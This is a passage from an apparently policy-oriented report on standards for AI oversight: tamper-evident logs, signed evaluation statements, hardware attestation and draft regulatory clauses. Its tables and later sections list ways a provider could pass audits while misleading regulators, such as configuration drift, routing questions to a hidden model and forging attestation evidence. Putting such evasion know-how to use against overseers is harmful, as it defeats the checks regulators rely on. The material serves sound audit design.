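| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | While the model is in use, plus five years | No | Test records must let a third party repeat the tests | No |
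| Illinois SB 315 | The law sets a rule for audit results | None reported | Annual independent audit | None reported |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, Virginia HB 797 | No duty on developers | No | Groundwork for future audits | No |
| White House accord | Control standards due 31 January 2027 | Not yet settled | Outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Not yet settled |
| Chip Security Act, as introduced | No fixed period | Exporters must report tampering with chips | Location verification | Method left to the Commerce Department |
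| EU qualified electronic ledger | No fixed period | Yes | Supervision, and an audit at least every two years | No |
| NIST SP 800-53 audit controls | The organisation decides | Cryptographic protection at the high baseline | Depends on the agency or contract | No |

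## Which standards a rule could cite today

Few current rules specify how an outsider could detect a changed record. A rule could fill that gap by citing a technical standard, but not one that hardly anyone uses, such as RFC 9162 for certificate logs, or one that leaves almost everything optional, such as the Entity Attestation Token (EAT).

### Six tests for a standard

Before citing a standard, a regulator should ask:

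- Has a recognised body published a stable text?
- Have at least two independent teams built it? If only one has, its software may depend on choices that the text doesn't mention.
- Are there conformance tests, meaning sample inputs with known correct results?
- Can anyone read and implement it without a competitor's permission?
- Does it give a clear pass or fail?
- Is somebody able to check compliance?

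The IETF has long been interested in independent implementations. The *BCP Index* lists Dusseault and Sparks's 2009 guide to reporting how well such implementations work together.

Rule-writers also need to consider who will check compliance with a standard. In the UK, an accredited body must assess any company that offers "qualified" trust services, the highest grade of services such as electronic signatures. But OfDIA's *Enhancing digital trust through trust services* (2026) reports that no UK-registered company offers them. A rule that required a UK-registered provider of qualified services would therefore be impossible to follow, even if the standard it cited was good.

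The table applies the six tests to the main standards covered so far. "Profile" means that a regulator could cite the standard together with a profile, a document that fixes the standard's options for one use. "No" under conformance tests means that no official test suite is known.

| Standard | Stable text | Independent versions | Conformance tests | Open to all | Clear pass or fail | Someone to check | Verdict |
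|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFC 3161 timestamps | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ready |
| RFC 9942 receipts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ready |
| RFC 9162 tree and proofs | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ready, as a definition |
| RFC 9943 (SCITT) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Profile |
| C2SP witness specifications | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Profile |
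| in-toto statements | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Profile |
| OpenSSF Model Signing | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Profile |
| TPM 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Profile |
| RFC 9711 (EAT) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Profile |
| AMD, Intel and NVIDIA evidence | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Profile |
| SCRAPI | Nearly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Too early |
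| CoRIM, AR4SI and EAR | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | Too early |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Nearly | Unknown | No | Paid | No | No | Too early |
| prEN 18229-1 | No | Unknown | No | Paid | No | No | Too early |
| TRACE, TMIF, VAP and agent conversation records | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Too early |

The standards that are ready to cite have narrow uses, such as dating a document or confirming that a log registered it. Anyone with the right public keys can check a timestamp or log receipt, and competent checkers will get the same result.

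No attestation standard is ready for a rule to cite alone. TPM 2.0 comes closest, but a valid TPM quote means little until somebody decides which measurements to accept. RFC 9334 isn't in the table because it sets no requirements.

SCITT needs a profile because Birkholz and colleagues deliberately left it to profiles and implementation choices to determine which statements a service admits. There is good evidence that SCITT can be implemented. The IESG, the group that approves IETF standards, lists the same three implementations for it as for SCRAPI. At an IETF hackathon, services from Microsoft and DataTrails issued receipts for the same signed statement, and a third company verified the receipts.

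It is less certain that SCITT is practical at scale. Livingood, in *draft-ietf-scitt-architecture-20 telechat Iotdir review*, called it "very worth proceeding with" but expected its practicality to become clear only in later drafts that build on it. Nobody has yet written the draft a regulator needs, which would apply SCITT to AI evaluations.

ISO/IEC 24970 could move up to "profile" once a regulator has the final published text. The regulator would have to add its own integrity requirement, since the draft let each company set its own level.

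Some drafts look more finished than they are. *AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026) describes "a cryptographic verification standard" with eight control areas, three maturity levels and a public registry, but it is an individual Internet-Draft from one company, Certisyn. It requires that the same claims and evidence always produce the same result, but puts the scoring method out of scope, so a competitor couldn't reproduce a result from the text. Only partners that the "protocol operator" designates may issue results. Like every Internet-Draft, it carries a notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress".

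### The case for naming standards now

The argument for naming standards in AI rules today runs like this:

1. A company's own records are weak evidence, so a rule should require something better.
2. Standards that can supply it exist, and they will last.
3. Providers can follow them without depending on a few suppliers.
4. The cost is reasonable, even for small providers.
5. The rule would reach the systems that matter.
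6. A provider that complied would give the regulator useful evidence.

The claim about companies' own records is the least controversial. CDT notes that outside assessment could involve fewer conflicts of interest than purely internal reviews. The other claims all face serious objections.

Operators do not always adopt a published standard or keep using it. Log operators largely ignored RFC 9162, and Sigstore's newer log dropped the signing format that SCITT uses. Receipts can also become harder to verify over time. In the SCRAPI draft, Birkholz and colleagues warn that if a service stops publishing an old key, readers can no longer use its published keys to verify receipts signed with that key. They tell readers to keep the keys themselves. Readers can also request a fresh receipt, but only while the service still exists.

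This objection is strong against naming a particular service but weaker against naming a format, because a regulator that keeps the statement, the receipt and the keys can check them without the operator's help. The rule should therefore name the format, let providers change operators, and require the regulator to keep copies.

**Would the rule favour a few chip makers?** It probably would if it named their evidence formats. A rule that accepted only AMD, Intel and NVIDIA evidence would exclude models that Google runs on its own chips, and a new chip maker would have to persuade the regulator as well as its customers. Citing EAT instead would help only a little, because each manufacturer would still decide what to measure. The regulator could publish criteria that any manufacturer can meet and keep the list of accepted hardware outside the law, where it is easier to update. The rule would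 still depend on very few companies, as the AI industry already does.

The log would cost a small provider little, since many providers can share one, but the audit would be expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that even their most basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A leading developer could easily pay that, but it could ruin a start-up. A revenue threshold like the one in California's SB 53 would solve most of this problem, though it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

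If a developer publishes a model's weights, a rule about its servers doesn't reach the thousands of other people who can run the model. Brundage and colleagues say they don't directly address auditing such models. Ansari treats them as a gap in coverage and notes that fine-tuning (further training) can remove a model's built-in safeguards. Controls on the platform that hosts the model may survive fine-tuning.

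The objection rules out attested serving for open models, except where a cloud company hosts them. It is weaker against registered evaluations, which work better for open models than for closed ones because anyone can hash the published files and check the result against the evaluator's statement. But a modified copy has a different hash, so no entry in the log would describe it.

The most important objection to such a rule is that compliance may not prove much. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that once a measure becomes a target, people work towards the measure instead of what it was supposed to indicate. If a rule counted receipts, a provider could comply by registering dozens of easy tests. Salfeld-Nebgen makes a related point about automated rules for AI agents, which is that software can faithfully enforce a policy that is wrong. A better file format can't solve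 this problem, so the rule itself has to specify what the evaluator tests, what the statement contains and who checks it.

### The case for requiring properties only

The alternative is to write down what the records must make possible and let providers choose the method. For example:

> An outsider must be able to detect any change to an incident record after the provider files it, including a change the provider's management orders.

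This sentence would make sense without any of the standards in the table. It doesn't tie anyone to a particular chip maker, and it requires no particular signature method, so it would not have needed amending when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that they had found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography. It also avoids the flaw in NIST's AU-9 control, which protects logs only against "unauthorised" changes.

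The drawback is that somebody has to judge each method. One provider might offer a witnessed log and another a hash chain with a weekly email to its lawyers. A small agency might not have anyone who can tell whether the second is good enough. Providers couldn't be sure they had complied, and results in different formats would be hard to compare.

Brundage and colleagues lean towards specifying properties. They warn that rigid standards can turn into "procedural box-ticking that misses actual risks", and that traditional standards take years to update while AI changes within months. They want durable goals with practices that can evolve, as in financial auditing. But they also warn that overly flexible standards encourage companies to shop for a favourable opinion.

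People who argue for a particular format have often built one. Hillier says that no published standard produces a reproducible monthly record of how a company governs its AI agents, and offers Certisyn's draft to fill the gap. The companies behind TRACE have a similar interest. They could all still be right about the gap, but a regulator should get advice from people with no commercial stake in the choice.

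Combining a legal requirement with a list of standards works better than using either alone. The law would state the required property and whom the records must be protected against. A technical schedule, which the regulator could update without new legislation, would list exact versions of standards that meet the requirement. A provider could use another method if it showed that method to be at least as strong. This is close to how harmonised standards work in the EU.

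### Where logs and attestation fit in the assurance levels

The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose give a rough timetable for the schedule. Their estimates date from January 2026:

| Level | Length and cost | How the auditor learns what the company runs | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Relies heavily on what the company says | Already |
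| 2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Compares statistical patterns in the answers of the audited and deployed models | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Monitors systems continuously and accounts for computing power | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Uses hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Possibly late 2027 |

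The dates for levels 3 and 4 assumed that large investments would begin soon.

Tamper-evident logging and hardware attestation appear by name only at level 4, which requires tamper-evident logs across a company's whole infrastructure, with formally verified software. A log that holds only signed evaluation statements is a far smaller project, and an auditor at level 1 could use it now, so a regulator need not wait for level 4.

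Attestation could also help at level 2. The statistical comparison at that level needs no special hardware, but Brundage and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish its limits more rigorously, and that few have studied whether it could detect changes to system prompts or filters. Attestation can cover both prompts and filters if the server program measures them.

Even at level 4, attestation is only one of several checks. Auditors would also take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering, pay whistleblowers who report hidden computing power, and hire teams to attack the verification system.

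### A sample clause on evaluation statements

The following clause is a draft for testing. It uses standards that are ready, or that need only the details it supplies:

A rule could require an accredited evaluator to register a signed statement before testing a covered model, giving the hash of the weights, the test and its version, and the planned number of runs. Within 14 days of finishing or abandoning the test, the evaluator would register a second statement with every result, the hash of the tested configuration and a salted hash of the full report. Statements would have to follow RFC 9943, with the model number assigned by the regulator in the subject field. Receipts would have to follow RFC 9942 and use the RFC9162_SHA256 log structure. The provider would not be allowed to control the transparency service, which would have to reject incomplete statements, obtain signatures from at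 least four of the regulator's five listed witnesses for each checkpoint, and send the regulator a full copy of the log every day. The provider would not be allowed to sell access to the model until the regulator had both statements, their receipts and the report.

The statement registered before the test is meant to expose abandoned evaluations. If an evaluator registers a test in March and never registers a result, the regulator can ask why.

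The assigned model number gives evaluators a common name for the subject. RFC 9943 lets each evaluator choose its own name, though evaluators may agree on a shared one. If one wrote "model-12" and another "Model 12 Pro", a search could miss half the results. The daily copy is necessary because SCRAPI has no request for listing entries. If four of the five witnesses must sign, any two sets of signers share at least three members, so two dishonest witnesses couldn't hide a split view.

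Naming one log structure keeps the auditor's software simple. However, the IETF working group's agenda for its Vienna meeting included receipt profiles for two others, CCF and MMR, and a service built on either might not qualify under this clause until the regulator updated it.

An auditor would check compliance in five steps:

1. Verify the signatures, receipts and witness signatures.
2. Confirm that the evaluator was accredited on the date of each statement.
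3. Search the log for the model number and match every planned test to a result.
4. Hash the weights, configuration and report, and compare the hashes with the statements.
5. Repeat a sample of the tests.

Software can do the first three steps in seconds. Hashing the weights requires access to the provider's files, and repeating tests takes skilled people. Brundage and colleagues say that if the provider refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

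A provider could still comply and mislead the regulator:

| What the provider does | How to close the gap |
|---|---|
| Practises on the test in private until the model passes | Let the evaluator write new questions and keep them secret |
| Submits its safest model and runs a riskier one internally | Cover internal models, and compare the provider's list of models with its computing records |
| Loosens the filters after the test | Require a new statement for every significant change, and attest the configuration |
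| Hires the most lenient accredited evaluator | Let the regulator assign evaluators |
| Abandons a bad test, alters the weights slightly and asks for a new model number | Make the provider declare which earlier model each new one came from |

Brundage and colleagues call the trick with the safest model "portfolio blindness" and the trick with the filters "configuration drift". Both can also happen without intent to deceive. In either case, the auditor's finding about the tested model would be correct, but readers would draw the wrong conclusion about the company.

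With these amendments, a government could put the clause into a purchasing contract now. It should begin with a few evaluators, and it would need to recruit the five witnesses itself.

### A sample clause on attested serving

The second clause would require a provider to answer government requests with the model that the evaluator tested:

> 1. A provider shall answer a public body's requests only from machines that hold a current result from a verifier approved by the regulator.
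> 2. Before issuing a result, the verifier shall confirm that:
>    - the machine's processors and GPUs are on the regulator's hardware list and run the listed firmware versions or later ones;
>    - the launch measurement matches a reviewed build in an approved transparency log;
>    - the hashes of the loaded weights, configuration and safety monitor match those in a registered evaluation statement;
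>    - the evidence covers the verifier's nonce and the key that secures the public body's connection.
> 3. The result shall be an EAT that follows the regulator's profile and expires within 24 hours. The verifier shall treat anything it cannot check as a failure and keep the raw evidence for five years.
> 4. The public body's gateway shall refuse any connection without a current result.

A fact can change after somebody checks it but before somebody relies on it, a problem Salfeld-Nebgen describes in a different setting. The expiry time limits this risk, and a shorter period reduces it further but doesn't remove it. The connection key gives some extra protection, because a provider that restarts the machine with different software should lose the key and need a new result.

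An auditor shouldn't only confirm that a good machine passes. It should also try machines and results that ought to fail:

| Trial | Correct outcome |
|---|---|
| The approved build, weights and configuration | Accept |
| The approved build with different weights | Reject |
| The approved weights with the safety monitor switched off | Reject |
| Evidence with yesterday's nonce | Reject |
| Genuine evidence from one machine and a connection to another | Reject |
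| Valid evidence from a GPU with outdated firmware | Reject |
| Valid evidence with no reference value for the safety monitor | Reject |

A verifier that passes all seven trials can still approve a misleading service. Suppose the approved program treats a second model as a "tool". It loads the evaluated weights, forwards each difficult question to a cheaper model elsewhere and returns that model's answer. The hashes all match, so only someone who read the program and its list of tools would notice. The clause therefore depends on a careful review of each build.

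The provider could also change how much computing power the model uses to answer each question. Many models give better answers, and may have more dangerous abilities, when they use more. If the evaluator tested a low setting and customers get a high one, the test is weak evidence about the service, even though the weights are the same. The hashed configuration should therefore include that setting.

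The clause covers only government requests, so the provider could serve everyone else a different model. A provider that owns the data centre could also attack the hardware and forge the evidence.

This clause is suitable for a pilot, preferably in a neutral company's data centre, but not yet for a general legal duty. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the leading companies run early pilots of advanced audits and that independent teams try to fake the evidence. A pilot of this clause should include such a team from the start.

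### What is still missing

Both clauses had to invent details that a profile or an institution should supply. Five gaps matter most:

| Missing piece | Who is working on it | What they have so far |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed attestation claims for AI models | The Linux Foundation's TRACE project; OpenSSF; the IETF's RATS group | A draft record with a field for the weights' hash, a way to hash model files, and a general token format |
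| A shared vocabulary of AI events | ISO and IEC; CEN and CENELEC; authors of individual IETF drafts | Logging standards at or near completion that leave many choices to the company |
| Accredited verifiers | California and Virginia, for AI auditors | A register and planned recommendations |
| Independent witnesses for AI logs | C2SP, Google, Geomys and IPng, for logs in general | A protocol and test services |
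| Conformance tests | IETF working groups and open-source projects, informally | Hackathons and sample files |

Attested serving would benefit most from a shared definition of claims about models. Verifiers need to know whether "the hash of the model" covers the tokenizer, the compressed weights or the original weights. OpenSSF's signed list of files is a good starting point, and TRACE has a place for the hash, but someone has to specify how a server computes it after loading the model.

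A shared vocabulary of events matters more for incident records. If one provider logs a "blocked request" and another calls the same kind of event a "safety intervention", a regulator can't count such events across the industry. Standards for identifying AI agents are also incomplete. Otsuka and colleagues graded ten documents and found only one, the WIMSE/SPIFFE approach to identifying running programs, ready for production. This approach can show that a trusted program is running but not what the program will do next.

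Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be accredited through certificates at several levels, with specialisms such as cybersecurity, and want a body to audit the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US nonprofit that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The AI version would need government approval for its standards and could fine auditors or revoke their credentials. One way to check an auditor's work would be to give a second auditor the same access and compare their conclusions. Verifiers of attestation evidence would need a similar scheme. The UK's experience with trust services suggests checking that companies want to join before making accreditation compulsory.

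Witnesses need funding and long-term commitments more than new technology. The IETF has formed a working group called PLANTS, for "PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures". Its work concerns web certificates, so it may improve the tools that AI logs share with the web, but it won't recruit witnesses for AI logs.

Conformance tests are probably the easiest gap to fill. Without waiting for another standard, a regulator could turn the seven trials above into test files, publish the correct outcome for each, and require every verifier to pass before approval. It could do the same with evaluation statements that have a bad signature, a missing field or a receipt from the wrong log.
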